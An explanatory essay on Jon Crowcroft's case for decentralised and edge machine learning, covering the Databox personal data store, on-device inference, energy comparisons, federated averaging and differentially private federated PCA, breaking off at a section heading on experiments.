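# Jon Crowcroft on decentralised, edge and federated machine learning for privacy

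## Crowcroft's case against central collection of personal data

Jon Crowcroft, Marconi Professor of Communications Systems at the University of Cambridge, has spent most of his career on how the internet carries data. For more than a decade he has also argued that personal data should stay with the people it describes, and that machine learning should run where the data is. He made the engineering arguments first and the economic and political ones later.

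Crowcroft's publication list, *Papers and some old projects*, shows that he worked on network coding techniques before he turned to decentralised privacy. In 2001 he co-wrote internet standards on forward error correction, in which a sender adds coded redundancy so that the receiver can rebuild lost packets. In 2006 he co-wrote a paper on network coding, which mixes packets in transit. In 2014 he took part in a seminar on decentralised privacy, and his 2015 paper on the subject applies the coding idea to personal files.

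### The basic terms

Suppose a phone app uses the motion sensor to work out whether the phone's owner is walking, cycling or sitting. The app contains a model, which is a formula whose output depends on a large set of numbers called the model parameters. During training, a program runs the formula on sensor readings labelled with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Inference is using the trained model to classify a new reading, for example as "cycling".

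A central platform gathers many people's data and processes it on machines its owner controls. If an app that tracks movement works this way, the company ends up with a record of when each customer moves and sits still. The edge means devices at or near the place where the data is produced, such as a phone, a home hub or a local server. A phone can run inference on its own readings without sending them anywhere, but one person's readings provide little data for training.

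Federated learning avoids that. Each phone trains on its own readings and sends model updates, not the readings, to an aggregator, a machine that combines updates from many phones into one shared model. In decentralised learning there is no single aggregator, and the phones exchange and combine updates among themselves. *Smart Grid IoT Framework for Predicting Energy Consumption* describes one version, in which every device averages its own parameters with encrypted ones from its peers. However, each device needs enough computing power to do the machine learning itself.

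Crowcroft distinguishes federated learning (FL) from decentralised learning, which people often confuse. "FL is not decentralised", wrote Crowcroft (2026) in *Re-decentralization*, the slides for a talk in January. The reason, given in *Decentralize the feedback infrastructure!* (2020), is that a company like Google still orchestrates the learning centrally, even though the data stays on users' phones.

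### Wealth, control and the tempting target

Crowcroft, Tyson and Mortier (2020) set out the political side of the case in *Redhouse Gases*, a manifesto that they describe as "very personal views". By centralisation they mean "ownership and management", not the location of the machines. The old national telephone companies spread some of their technical operations widely but were still centralised, because each had one owner. Ride-hailing is centralised in the same way today, since the drivers own the cars but one company owns the platform. By this definition, a cloud provider with data centres on five continents is centralised, and would still be if it moved its servers closer to its customers. Crowcroft and his co-authors want re-decentralisation, which would move ownership and management of internet services from a few large companies back to many parties.

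They first argue that concentrated data leads to concentrated wealth, and that its holders feel a "tremendous temptation" to live off rent (income from owning something) rather than produce new goods and services. They ask for a "modest push-back" and say they are not attacking digital capitalism. In slides he wrote alone, *Campaign for Re-Decentralization*, Crowcroft (2024) says more bluntly that a data centre brings both economies of scale and "infinite temptation" to use everything in it. The slides hint at a remedy, an open decentralised system in which each person brings their own resources, so the business can grow "without need for exploit".

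In the manifesto, Crowcroft and his co-authors give little evidence for the rent argument. They cite Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* but give no figures for how much platform profit comes from personal data and how much from running a service that people want. They also mention a fix that needs no decentralisation, which is to change the business model. Removing the temptation to target advertising, they write, "may be a big step to not needing edge cloud/storage". If they are right, the rent argument counts mainly against advertising and only indirectly against central ownership.

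They illustrate the loss of control with a pair of shoes. Someone who buys the shoes has no further dealings with the shop, but someone who rents them starts to get messages saying that the soles are wearing out, that they aren't walking enough, or that their doctor may need to know. Another message suggests a dating site, based on a guess about the wearer's sexuality. The shoes are the same, but the renter has an ongoing relationship with the supplier, who can watch them. A user of the activity app on a central platform is in nearly the same position as the renter.

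Crowcroft and his co-authors argue that people should control how their data is used, rather than own it the way they own shoes. They don't consider data property, because a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original where it was. They divide control into agency (the power to act, for instance to share or delete), legibility (understanding what others know about you) and negotiability (being able to change the terms). The shoe example is slightly misleading, because a bought shoe with a sensor in it can send readings to its maker just as a rented one can. Buying a thing brings control only if the buyer also decides where the readings go.

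A central store also attracts thieves. The manifesto's example is Microsoft's Passport, an early service that verified people's identity for other services. As more services rely on one such passport, a break-in does more damage, which makes the passport "too tempting a target." The three authors sketch a replacement that would answer narrow questions, such as whether a person is over 21, without storing the fingerprint or face scan used to answer them. They concede that they know of no convincing way to decide whom everyone should trust at the root of a fully decentralised version.

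### The 2015 paper on resilience and privacy

Crowcroft had proposed an engineering answer to the target problem five years earlier, as sole author of *On the duality of resilience and privacy* (2015). He starts by observing that cloud storage gains economies of scale but loses resilience. The usual remedy is to keep more copies, and Crowcroft finds two faults with it. Identical copies share the same flaws, so whatever breaks one breaks them all. The University of Cambridge's account of the paper compares the copies to a small gene pool facing a new disease. Each extra copy also gives an attacker another place to steal the whole file from.

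Crowcroft would therefore encode the data instead of copying it, as others do. Users would carry most of the data they need on a phone, and a computer at home would be the "master" point of contact. Across the wider network, bits of each piece of information would be interwoven with bits of others, like threads in a tapestry. To read any one item, an attacker would have to know where all its threads were and unpick several of them.

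Secret sharing, a textbook technique used here as an illustration and not Crowcroft's own design, shows how one code can protect data against both machine failure and snooping, which is the duality in the paper's title. To share a secret number *s*, the data's owner picks a random number *r* and defines the line *f*(*x*) = *s* + *rx*, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime. The phone stores *f*(1), the home computer *f*(2) and a friend's machine *f*(3). Any two of these values determine the line and therefore *s* = *f*(0), so the data survives the loss of one machine. A single value is compatible with every possible *s*, so a thief who steals the value from one machine learns nothing about the secret.

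For a fixed number of sites, more privacy means less resilience. If there are *n* sites and it takes *k* pieces to rebuild the data, the owner can still rebuild it after losing *n* − *k* sites, and a thief who robs *k* − 1 sites cannot. Those two numbers always add up to *n* − 1. With six sites, setting *k* = 3 protects against three losses and two thefts, while *k* = 5 protects against one loss and four thefts. Improving both requires more sites.

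The arithmetic also holds only if the sites fail independently. If the phone, the home computer and the friend's machine all run software with the same security flaw, one attack can collect every piece. Crowcroft therefore asks for diversity as well as distribution. He says distribution lowers the risk of losing everyone's data at once, while diversity makes it harder to get at one person's data.

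Coordinating many unreliable machines is the obvious difficulty. Crowcroft answers that most data in the cloud never changes once written, so the system mainly has to append new items, which makes checking integrity fairly simple. He is less persuasive on an older objection by Charles Blake and Rodrigo Rodrigues, who argued that a system can have only two of high availability, scalable storage and a changing population of peers. Crowcroft calls this way of choosing three properties a common rhetorical trick. Even if it is, when peers keep leaving, the others still have to rebuild the missing pieces over home broadband.

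The paper is mostly about storage, and ordinary training software can't read data stored in scattered fragments. Crowcroft's roadmap has five steps. The first three are a working storage system, a cheap way of paying for it, and laws that let people pool their machines. Learning from the data comes in only at the fourth, a decentralised form of differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a result). The fifth is faster homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted.

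### The ransomware argument

Ten years later, on a slide in *Governance of (and by) FL*, prepared for an online talk on 24 October, Crowcroft (2025) listed central systems in the UK that ransomware had brought to a standstill in the previous six months: "Tescos", the Co-op, airport check-in, nursery schools and Jaguar Land Rover. Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money to restore them. He wrote that decentralised or federated systems "might be less vulnerable".

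News reports support his descriptions of two of the five cases. Risky Business' *UK to bail out Jaguar Land Rover* reported that a ransomware attack on 31 August shut all the carmaker's production lines and that the government then agreed to underwrite a £1.5 billion loan. Production began to resume in early October, according to Keystone Law's *What can businesses learn from the Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack?* (2025). The EU's cybersecurity agency attributed the September disruption at airport check-ins to ransomware aimed at MUSE, a check-in and boarding system operated by the American company Collins Aerospace, according to DW's *Airport cyberattacks* (2025). Computer Weekly listed Heathrow, Berlin, Brussels and Dublin among the airports where staff switched to manual procedures.

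The other three fit less well:

- **The Co-op.** Attackers got in and copied members' data, but the ransomware never ran. The hackers themselves complained to the BBC, in *They yanked their own plug*, that the company had taken its own systems offline first. It was still an expensive episode: ThaiCERT's *Cyberattack on Co-op Causes Over $275 Million in Losses* (2025) put the lost revenue at about £206 million and the number of members affected at up to 6.5 million.
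- **Nursery schools.** This was theft and extortion at the Kido chain. The hackers claimed to hold data on more than 8,000 children and said that every Kido nursery in the UK was affected, The Guardian reported.
- **Tesco.** It appears in the coverage as a helper. Grocery Gazette's *Tesco lent stock to M&S and Co-op amid cyber attack disruptions* (2025) also reported that M&S, which is missing from the slide, had its website offline for nearly two months and expected to lose up to £300 million in profit. Crowcroft may have had in mind Peter Green Chilled, a distributor that supplies Tesco and other supermarkets; ITPro's *Everything we know about the Peter Green Chilled cyber attack* covered a ransomware attack on it in May.

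The airport failure is the best example for Crowcroft's case for federation, because a fault in one supplier's system disrupted airports in several countries at once. Separate systems would probably have contained the damage. However, airlines use MUSE because sharing check-in desks and kiosks is simpler and cheaper for them.

The attack on the Co-op comes close to a natural experiment. Its executives told MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the company keeps its systems heavily segregated, so the attack stayed largely in one zone while online sales and payments continued. Because a single company owned all these systems, the Co-op was still central by the manifesto's definition. The group also supplies other, independent co-operative societies. Separate ownership kept the attackers from reaching their computers directly, which supports Crowcroft, but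 their deliveries still suffered because they depended on the group's depots.

The attackers got in by impersonating an employee and answering enough security questions to get an account reset. A federation has more accounts and more help desks to fool, and some of its members will be less careful than a large retailer. *Decentralisation in the blockchain space* cites 2017 work by Troncoso and colleagues showing that naive decentralisation can multiply the routes of attack. If every member of a federation runs the same software, they also share its flaws. In his 2024 slides, Crowcroft complains of a digital "gene pool size of 1", a problem a federation can have as easily as a cloud. In the abstract for the October talk, *The Challenges of Governance in Federated Learning*, Crowcroft (2025) warns that federated learning faces all the potential attacks that earlier internet systems went through.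 "Might" therefore seems the right word. These cases also don't bear directly on machine learning, since the attacks mainly disrupted deliveries to shops, car production and airport check-in, and federated training would not have moved the systems behind those.

### What central services do well

According to the University of Cambridge's account of the 2015 paper, people use the cloud because their data is available anywhere with a connection, someone else manages it, and the provider's costs stay low. Crowcroft agrees that the cloud sets the standard. In slides of April 2025, Crowcroft noted that cloud services typically keep three copies of data, and that measurements of mobile and wifi links suggest edge devices would need about six. Part of the reason, given in the manifesto, is that home connections usually upload more slowly than they download, and outages can last for hours. Keeping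 twice as many copies takes more storage, and users must find friends, relatives or colleagues to hold them.

Network effects also weaken his case. In 2015 he argued that a peer-to-peer network would quickly overtake any central one, because each newcomer brings resources as well as demand and the network's value grows roughly with the square of its membership. But the square law counts possible connections between users, and the users of a central platform have just as many. By 2020 he and his co-authors were describing the same effect as a "powerful attractor" towards the big services. Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues (2012), in *A Critical Look at Decentralized Personal Data Architectures*, had already found that many kinds of decentralised design had seen little adoption, and they questioned whether such designs were feasible or desirable. Crowcroft acknowledged the poor uptake in 2015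 and suggested that it was "perhaps" just too early.

*Medical record*, a paper comparing central and local storage of health records, gives the security argument for central storage, which is that one team of specialists can defend a whole system under common rules. It replies that a local site can set access rights more simply, for instance by refusing all changes from outside its own network. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on who would run the local machine, since a hospital has technical staff and most households don't.

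In the manifesto, Crowcroft and colleagues write that centralisation has had consequences, "some, but not all of which are bad", and they accept that an innovator who wants to grow fast will probably build on the cloud. They also suggest a mixed approach, in which paid providers hold some of the copies of a person's data and do some of the computing.

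## Keeping data and inference on personal devices

In 2015 Crowcroft and six colleagues at Cambridge, Queen Mary University of London and the University of Nottingham proposed the Databox, a small networked computer in the owner's home that would control who can use their personal data. *Personal Data*, by Chaudhry, Crowcroft and colleagues, suggests building it into a broadband router. Much of the data could stay where it already is, for instance with an online service, while the Databox keeps an index of it and the means of access. Data too sensitive for any cloud would stay on the box. Crowcroft and his colleagues don't expect the Databox to replace Facebook or Gmail, which would go on receiving personal data in return for their services.

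### One request, step by step

In their slides, *Containing Personal Data Processing with the Databox*, co-authors Mortier and Haddadi imagine a man called Henry whose bank wants to catch fraudulent card payments. The bank writes an app and puts it in the Databox app store. *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things* (2018) explains that each app comes with a manifest listing the data sources it needs and the processing it will do. Henry sees the manifest when he installs the app and decides whether to let it use his location. The box then blocks the app from any data he hasn't approved.

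Later, someone uses Henry's card for a large payment in Thailand. The bank asks the app whether Henry is in Thailand. The app checks his location on the Databox and sends back "no", and the bank refuses the payment. The Databox records all this in a log that Henry can read.

Here the bank receives one word, whereas on a central platform it would hold a history of Henry's movements. Henry can also withdraw his permission, which ends the bank's access because it has no copy of his location data. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that revoking access is effectively impossible once someone else has copied the data.

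Henry can't take back the answers he has already given, though, and each new one can reveal more about him. With *n* yes-or-no answers, an app can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, so 20 well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one place among a million. An app allowed to ask about Henry every hour could rebuild most of his history. *Personal Data* (Haddadi, Howard and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the same paper, lists repeated queries among the leaks that a Databox would have to prevent. The later version suggests releasing only aggregated results or using differential privacy. Neither suits the bank, which needs an exact answer about one man. Allowing the app to ask only when there is a payment to check would probably protect Henry better.

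The design follows the three principles that the 2020 manifesto repeats: legibility, agency and negotiability. The manifest and the log provide legibility, and Henry exercises agency when he grants or withdraws permission. Most data concerns several people, and negotiability here covers how its owner deals with the others and their wishes. The Databox does least for negotiability, and Chaudhry and colleagues put off joint data management until people have some experience of managing their own data.

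### The barriers, and what became of the Databox

The authors knew that many similar systems had failed, and they named the reasons they expected trouble:

- **Trust.** A box that can reach all of someone's data is potentially far more intrusive than any one company's store. The owner would hold all the keys and could unplug the box, but would still have to trust its software. The authors planned to make that open source.
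- **Usability.** One of the authors tried to gather their own digital records and ended up with an incomplete collection of more than 55 GB, including bank statements, children's health records and messages from over six services. None of the steps was hard, but together they took a lot of time. Most people won't do that before they see any benefit.
- **Cost.** Owners would have to pay to run the box, and companies might have to pay for data they now collect for nothing. The plan was to let users pay for services with money instead of data, but the authors didn't know how many would.
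- **Data about several people.** A home's energy readings describe everyone who lives there. Someone who avoids Gmail still can't keep their messages from Google if the recipients use it. Haddadi and colleagues cite one man's count of his own mailbox, in which 51% of the emails he replied to had come from Google.

Better engineering could ease the first three. The fourth would remain even if the Databox worked perfectly, because the owner of one box cannot control what other people do with their copies.

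The idea led to working prototypes. According to the University of Nottingham, a three-year, publicly funded research project began in October 2016, with the BBC, BT, Microsoft Research and Telefónica as partners. *Personal data management with the Databox* (Mortier, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), which Crowcroft co-wrote, described the software and an early prototype. The *Databox* page of Horizon, the research institute that worked on the system, describes a TV guide that adapted to what a household watched. In 2019 the BBC tested its own version, the BBC Box, which ran the Databox software on a cheap Raspberry Pi computer. By 2021, according to BBC R&D's *Personal data stores*, the BBC had moved on to newer kinds of personal data store.

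In his January 2026 slides, Crowcroft lists Solid and Bluesky's data stores among current examples of the approach. One reason he gives for preferring such stores to legal limits on where data may go is that law enforcement tends to react after the event, while a data store takes effect beforehand. However, apps for Solid and Bluesky normally read data out of the store and process it elsewhere, so they lose the feature that made revocation work in Henry's case.

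### Six copies at home against three in the cloud

A Databox is also useless when its owner can't reach it. Haddadi and colleagues note that it would have to survive power cuts and lost connections, and that firewalls and home routers often block incoming traffic. Earlier projects had turned to the cloud for this reason.

The usual remedy is to keep copies on other machines. In his slides *Espresso Martini* (2025), Crowcroft estimates six copies at the edge, compared with three in the cloud. The slides give no uptimes, so the figures here are only an illustration. If *n* machines fail independently and each is down a fraction *u* of the time, all of them are down at once a fraction *u*ⁿ of the time. For three cloud machines that are each up 99% of the time, that fraction is 0.01³, or one in a million. It is the same for six home machines that are each up 90% of the time (0.1⁶).

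This only covers reading, which needs just one available copy. Changing data safely is harder because the copies have to agree, and a common rule is that a majority of the machines must be up to accept a change. At least two of the three cloud machines are up 99.97% of the time, which leaves under three hours a year when nobody can make changes. At least four of the six home machines are up only 98.4% of the time, which leaves nearly six days a year. In January 2026 Crowcroft suggested getting round this by letting the best-connected machines form the majority and pass updates on to the slower ones afterwards. For common cases he would use append-only logs or data types that merge separate changes automatically.

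Coding, which Crowcroft recommended in 2015, would take less storage than full copies. The owner would split a file into coded pieces, each a third of its size, so that any three can rebuild it. If ten home machines hold one piece each and each machine is up 90% of the time, fewer than three machines are up only about four times in ten million. The ten pieces take up 3.3 times the size of the file, while six full copies take up six times its size, but the owner has to find ten hosts rather than six.

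All these figures assume that machines fail independently. Shared software is one reason to doubt that for homes, and location is another. Friends and relatives often live in the same area, so one power cut or one internet provider's fault can disconnect several of them. If such events took out all six machines for nine hours a year, the data would be unavailable 0.1% of the time, a thousand times more than the calculation suggests. A seventh copy with the same weaknesses would hardly help, so it would be better to find a host in another town with a different provider and different software.

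Cloud AI services from different providers can also fail at the same time. The DSHR's Blog post *Small Is Beautiful* (2026) cites a report that services from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and apparently Google's Gemini, had trouble within the same few hours in September 2026.

### Running a model on the device

Answering the bank's question takes only a lookup, but an app that recognises walking or cycling has to run a trained model. *Edge Intelligence* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey that Crowcroft co-wrote, describes several ways to do this near the user. One machine can run the whole model, several devices can each run part of it, or the edge can share the work with the cloud. The survey cites an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which a small deep-learning model for activity recognition ran on a phone and did better than simpler kinds of model.

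If the whole model runs on the phone, the raw readings never have to leave it and the app works without a connection, but running the model uses battery and memory. Privacy also depends on what the app does with the result. If it uploads the word "cycling" or "sitting" every minute, the company gets nearly the same record of the owner's activities as it would from the raw readings. This is why the Databox controls what apps may export as well as what they may read.

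Xu and colleagues write that edge processing "effectively protects users' privacy", but they count mobile base stations as part of the edge. These belong to the network operator, so moving data there from the cloud only changes which company has it.

If a model is too big for a device, storing its parameters less precisely can often shrink it. A model with 14 billion parameters needs 28 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter but only 7 GB at 4 bits, which just about fits on a phone with 8 GB. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found that going from 16 to 4 bits cut the energy per query by a factor of 3 to 3.5. It also lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a graduate-level test from 54.5% to 49.0%. That was still slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter model at full precision, so it seems best to choose the largest model that fits after shrinking.

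The third option is to split the model. A neural network is a chain of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. In Mortier and Haddadi's slides, the Databox runs the first few layers and sends the intermediate result to a company, which runs the rest. The company doesn't have to hand over its whole model, and the device does less work but needs a connection.

The intermediate result can still reveal a lot about the readings. In the simplest case, the first layer multiplies the readings *x* by a matrix *W* and the device sends *h* = *Wx*. If *W* has an inverse, the company can recover the readings exactly, as *x* = *W*⁻¹*h*. Later layers can discard information about the readings but can't add any, so a later split never reveals more than an earlier one, though the device has to compute more. Developers have to test whether a given split is private enough on the actual model.

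### How capable local models are

Home computers could not run general-purpose language models when Crowcroft co-wrote the Databox paper, but some now can. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the company Together AI, tested more than 20 language models on over a million queries. They counted a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion parameters at a time. Local models successfully answered 88.7% of the queries.

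That figure overstates the local models' performance because it assumes that something always picks the best of the 20-odd models for each query. One of the tests is multiple choice with ten options. If 20 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). This shows that the method can greatly inflate a score, but it doesn't estimate the actual bias, because real models do better than guessing and tend to make the same mistakes. The best single model got 71.4%, and the smallest Qwen3 model in the study, with 4 billion parameters, got 49.6%.

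The best single model, which has 120 billion parameters in total, also needs much more than an ordinary computer. The researchers ran it on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. It succeeded on 88.9% of everyday chat questions and 64.9% of reasoning questions. A chat answer counted as a success if another language model judged it at least as good as one from a large open model. The main results cover only single questions, and long tasks with tools are harder. On one set of assistant tasks, the better of two models on the Mac succeeded 14% of the time, and the same model on data-centre hardware succeeded only 16% of the time.

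Local models have improved quickly. The best single local model of 2023 answered 23.2% of the queries, and the best of 2024 answered 48.7%. Cloud models have improved too, so the gap between the two may not have narrowed as much. The tests date from October 2025, and DSHR's Blog lists newer hardware, including a chip announced in June 2026 that can run a 120-billion-parameter model on a laptop. A desktop built around the same parts costs about $5,200.

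Price matters to Crowcroft's argument because he wants everyone to have this kind of control. In their 2021 research agenda *Trustworthy and Sustainable Edge AI*, Ding, Janssen and Crowcroft asked whether the quality of edge services would depend on the hardware people can afford. For language models, it does. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same small model, Qwen3-4B at 4-bit precision, on a phone and two more powerful machines. The energy per query is power multiplied by time.

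| Device | Correct answers | Power | Time per query | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 W | 36.8 s | about 350 J |
| Mac Studio (M4 Max) | 44.5% | 240 W | 3.5 s | about 840 J |
| Workstation with Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 44.5% | 220 W | 2.5 s | about 550 J |

The phone uses the least energy, but it takes 37 seconds to answer and is usually wrong, so few people will wait for it. The delay also limits Crowcroft's claim, in his January 2026 slides, that decentralised systems can beat the cloud on latency. Xu and colleagues cite a face-recognition system that cut the delay from 900 to 169 milliseconds by using a nearby server instead of the cloud. The trip to the data centre takes up much of the time for a small model like that, but a language model on a phone takes far longer to compute its answer than the trip would take.

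### Does edge processing save energy?

Crowcroft has said at least twice that edge processing "saves energy", in his slides for *Scaling the Edge* (2020) and *Scaling the Federated Edge* (2023). He gives no figures in either set and doesn't say whose energy is saved. In *Federation, Generalisation, Heterogeneity or Edge v. In-Network compute?* (2021), he listed energy as something to measure.

His co-authored papers are more cautious about energy. Xu and colleagues list energy saving as an advantage of edge computing, but they mean the battery power a phone or headset saves by handing its work to a nearby server. Keeping the work on the phone uses more of its battery. Ding and colleagues write that matching the cloud's energy efficiency "can be a hard challenge", especially at large scale, because the cloud has been improving steadily.

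Measurements by Saad-Falcon and colleagues support this caution. When both chips ran identical models one query at a time, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip delivered 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max. A watt is one joule per second, so accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long each answer takes. The electricity bill depends on the joules used, and on accuracy per joule the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times better than the M4 Max. SambaNova's SN40L, another data-centre chip, was 6.5 to 7.4 times better.

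In practice the cloud's advantage is larger, because a data centre can process many people's queries together and a personal device usually can't. Processing 64 queries at a time cut the B200's energy use for an 8-billion-parameter model from 6,449 to 548 joules per query. Together, the paper's figures imply that the B200 then produces roughly 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max.

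Yet the same paper reports that sending suitable queries to local machines would cut total energy use by 64%, or by 80% if every query went to the right machine. This is compatible with the chip measurements because the comparison changes the size of the model as well as where it runs. In the simulation, the local machines run models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, while the cloud-only alternative sends every query to a model with 235 billion. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models. A cloud provider could run the same small models for the easy queries and, judging by the chip measurements, would save even more. The result therefore supports using small models, whether they run locally or in the cloud. Crowcroft makes a similar point in *sustAInability* (2024), saying that many cheaper AI techniques can do useful work without the architecture behind large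 language models.

The measurements cover only the AI chips, which leaves out data-centre cooling and the energy used to send data across the network. Including them would favour local inference. Counting manufacturing could favour either side, since a new home computer bought to run models adds to the total but a phone that someone already owns does not. Ding and colleagues complained that researchers paid little attention to manufacturing. A dedicated device also uses energy while idle. A hub that draws 5 watts all day uses 432,000 joules, enough for nearly 800 of the B200's batched queries.

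Crowcroft's claim is most plausible for the kind of app the Databox was designed for, where a small model processes a constant stream of sensor data that the app would otherwise have to upload in full. The Stanford tests used only text queries, so they don't cover that case.

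## Training a shared model without pooling the data

Federated learning can supply the small models that phones run. McMahan and colleagues introduced its basic method, federated averaging, in 2017.

### One round of federated averaging

Training takes many rounds, and each has four steps:

1. The aggregator picks some of the available phones and sends them the current model parameters.
2. Each phone adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors on its own readings, usually in several small steps.
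3. Each phone sends back its new parameters and the number of readings it used.
4. The aggregator averages the parameters, giving more weight to phones with more readings, and starts the next round from the result.

If phone *k* has *n*ₖ readings and returns the parameters *w*ₖ, and *n* is the total number of readings, the new parameters are

*w* = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ

Suppose three phones with 100, 300 and 600 readings return the values 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50 for one parameter. The new value is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.44. A plain average would give 0.37, because the phone with 100 readings would count as much as the one with 600.

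If each phone takes only one step per round, along the slope of its average error, the weighted average equals what a central platform would get from one step on all 1,000 readings. But contacting the aggregator after every step is slow, so phones usually take several steps per round. The match is then only approximate, because each phone's parameters drift towards what suits its owner. If one owner only cycles and another only walks, the average may suit neither very well.

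### Finding principal components on many devices

Crowcroft has also worked on a federated version of principal component analysis, a much older technique. *Federated Principal Component Analysis* (2020), by Grammenos, Mendoza-Smith, Crowcroft and Mascolo, describes a way for small devices to find the main patterns in their combined data. Crowcroft and Cecilia Mascolo supervised the lead author, Andreas Grammenos, as a doctoral student.

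If each record on a phone consists of 20 measurements of the phone's movement, the records are points in a space with 20 dimensions. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out. Each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. If three directions capture most of the spread, an app can replace the 20 numbers in each record with three. When the columns of *X* are the *n* records, with the average record subtracted from each, the principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix *XX*ᵀ/*n*, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

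Federated averaging doesn't work for principal components. A direction and its opposite describe the same component, so two phones that compute the same component may send *v* and −*v*, which average to zero. Grammenos and colleagues merge summaries instead.

Each phone's summary contains *r* directions, the columns of a matrix *U*, and the strength of each, in a diagonal matrix Σ. When the phone collects a new block of records, it places them next to the old summary *U*Σ and computes a singular value decomposition, the standard way to find a matrix's strongest directions. It keeps the strongest *r* and deletes the records. For images with 784 pixels and *r* = 6, the directions take up 4,704 numbers, while a full covariance matrix would take up 614,656. The phone can also change *r*, adding a direction when the weakest one still accounts for a large enough share of the total strength.

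An aggregator merges two phones' summaries in the same way. It places *U*₁Σ₁ next to *U*₂Σ₂, finds the strongest directions of the combined matrix and passes the result up a tree of aggregators until one summary remains at the root. This works because the pooled data satisfy

*XX*ᵀ = *X*₁*X*₁ᵀ + *X*₂*X*₂ᵀ = (*U*₁Σ₁)(*U*₁Σ₁)ᵀ + (*U*₂Σ₂)(*U*₂Σ₂)ᵀ

The two summaries therefore give the same components as the records. Sums don't depend on order, so the order of the data doesn't matter. The network doesn't have to wait for slow phones, because it can compute a result from the summaries it has and add the late ones when they arrive.

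However, the equation is exact only if the summaries keep every direction in the data, as the paper's proof assumes. Suppose phone A has 9 units of spread running north, and phones B and C each have 6 running east. Together they have 12 units running east and 9 running north, so a summary that keeps only one direction should keep east. But if every merge keeps only one direction and A merges with B first, the aggregator drops B's 6 units, then drops C's 6 because A's 9 is larger. If B and C merge first, the final summary keeps east. Keeping a few extra directions makes this error less likely.

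In comments on the NeurIPS page for *Federated Principal Component Analysis* (2020), a reviewer for the machine-learning conference raised a related problem, writing that cutting each device's data down to a few directions loses a lot of information when there are very many devices with few records each. The authors' reply did not convince the reviewer on this point, but the reviewer still raised the paper's score. Another reviewer objected that the paper never really addresses slow or missing devices. If a phone drops out, only its own data is lost, but if an aggregator near the root fails, the whole computation could fail.

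### What privacy noise costs

A summary can still reveal something about the records behind it, so each phone adds random noise to its covariance matrix before it extracts the directions. Grammenos and colleagues choose the amount of noise to satisfy (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy. A randomised algorithm *A* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

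P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

With *ε* = 0.1, changing one record can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the extra allowance *δ*. With *δ* = 0.05, an algorithm that published each record in full with a probability of 5% would satisfy the definition. The noise used here doesn't behave like that, but this possibility is why researchers usually set *δ* far below one divided by the number of records.

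For *n* records with *d* features, each scaled to a length of at most 1, the paper draws the noise for each entry of the covariance matrix from a normal distribution with standard deviation

*ω* = (4*d*/(*εn*)) √(2 ln(*d*²/(*δ*√(2π)))) + √2/(*n*√*ε*)

Because *n* is in the denominators, a phone with few records has to add a lot of noise. With 20 features, *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, one machine holding 5,000 records adds noise of about 0.64 per entry. If 100 phones hold 50 records each, every phone has to add noise of about 64. Averaging the 100 noisy matrices would cancel part of it and leave about 6.4, ten times as much as with pooled data. In general, splitting the same records among *m* phones multiplies the noise left after averaging by √*m*. Making *δ* much stricter has a smaller effect, since lowering it to one in a million raises the pooled figure only from 0.64 to 0.98.

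No eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix can exceed 1, since no record has a length greater than 1. The strength of a 20 × 20 matrix of random noise in its strongest direction is roughly 2√20 ≈ 9 times the noise per entry. This is nearly 6 for the pooled data, so even 5,000 records in one place are too few. Reducing that strength to 0.1 would take about 290,000 pooled records, or about 33 million phones with 50 records each.

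This is an illustration, because the paper merges subspaces rather than averaging matrices. Merging would probably do worse, because a phone that keeps six directions of a matrix that is almost all noise discards most of what it learned before any aggregator can cancel the noise.

Later theoretical work also found that splitting the data increases the error, though better methods allow the data to be split further before this happens. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Federated PCA and Estimation for Spiked Covariance Matrices*, worked out the smallest error that any private federated method can achieve when all the data come from one normal distribution with a few dominant directions. Up to constants and logarithms, a device with *n* records contributes the smaller of *n*/(*rd*) and (*nε*/(*rd*))², and the squared error is inversely proportional to the sum of the contributions. For one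 component in the example above, 100 phones contribute 6.25 in total and the pooled records 250, so splitting the data makes the squared error 40 times larger. But once each device has at least *rd*/*ε*² records, here 2,000, splitting does not increase the error at this level of precision. A hospital could easily have that many records, but many phones would not.

Li and colleagues also prove that enough devices can produce an accurate joint estimate even if every device's own estimate is useless. They call the 2020 method "sub-optimal" because it doesn't use the data's statistical structure, though this also means it doesn't have to assume that the data have any.

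In his doctoral thesis, *Federated Linear Dimensionality Reduction*, Grammenos (2021) says that differential privacy needs large samples, is of limited use for smaller datasets and is ideally applied to massive ones. That is true of the total amount of data, but in this method each phone's noise depends on how many records that phone has. The guarantee also covers one record at a time. The limit on how many times likelier one record can make an output is 1.1, but for all 50 records of one phone's owner it rises to as much as *e*⁵, or about 148.

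### What the experiments tested

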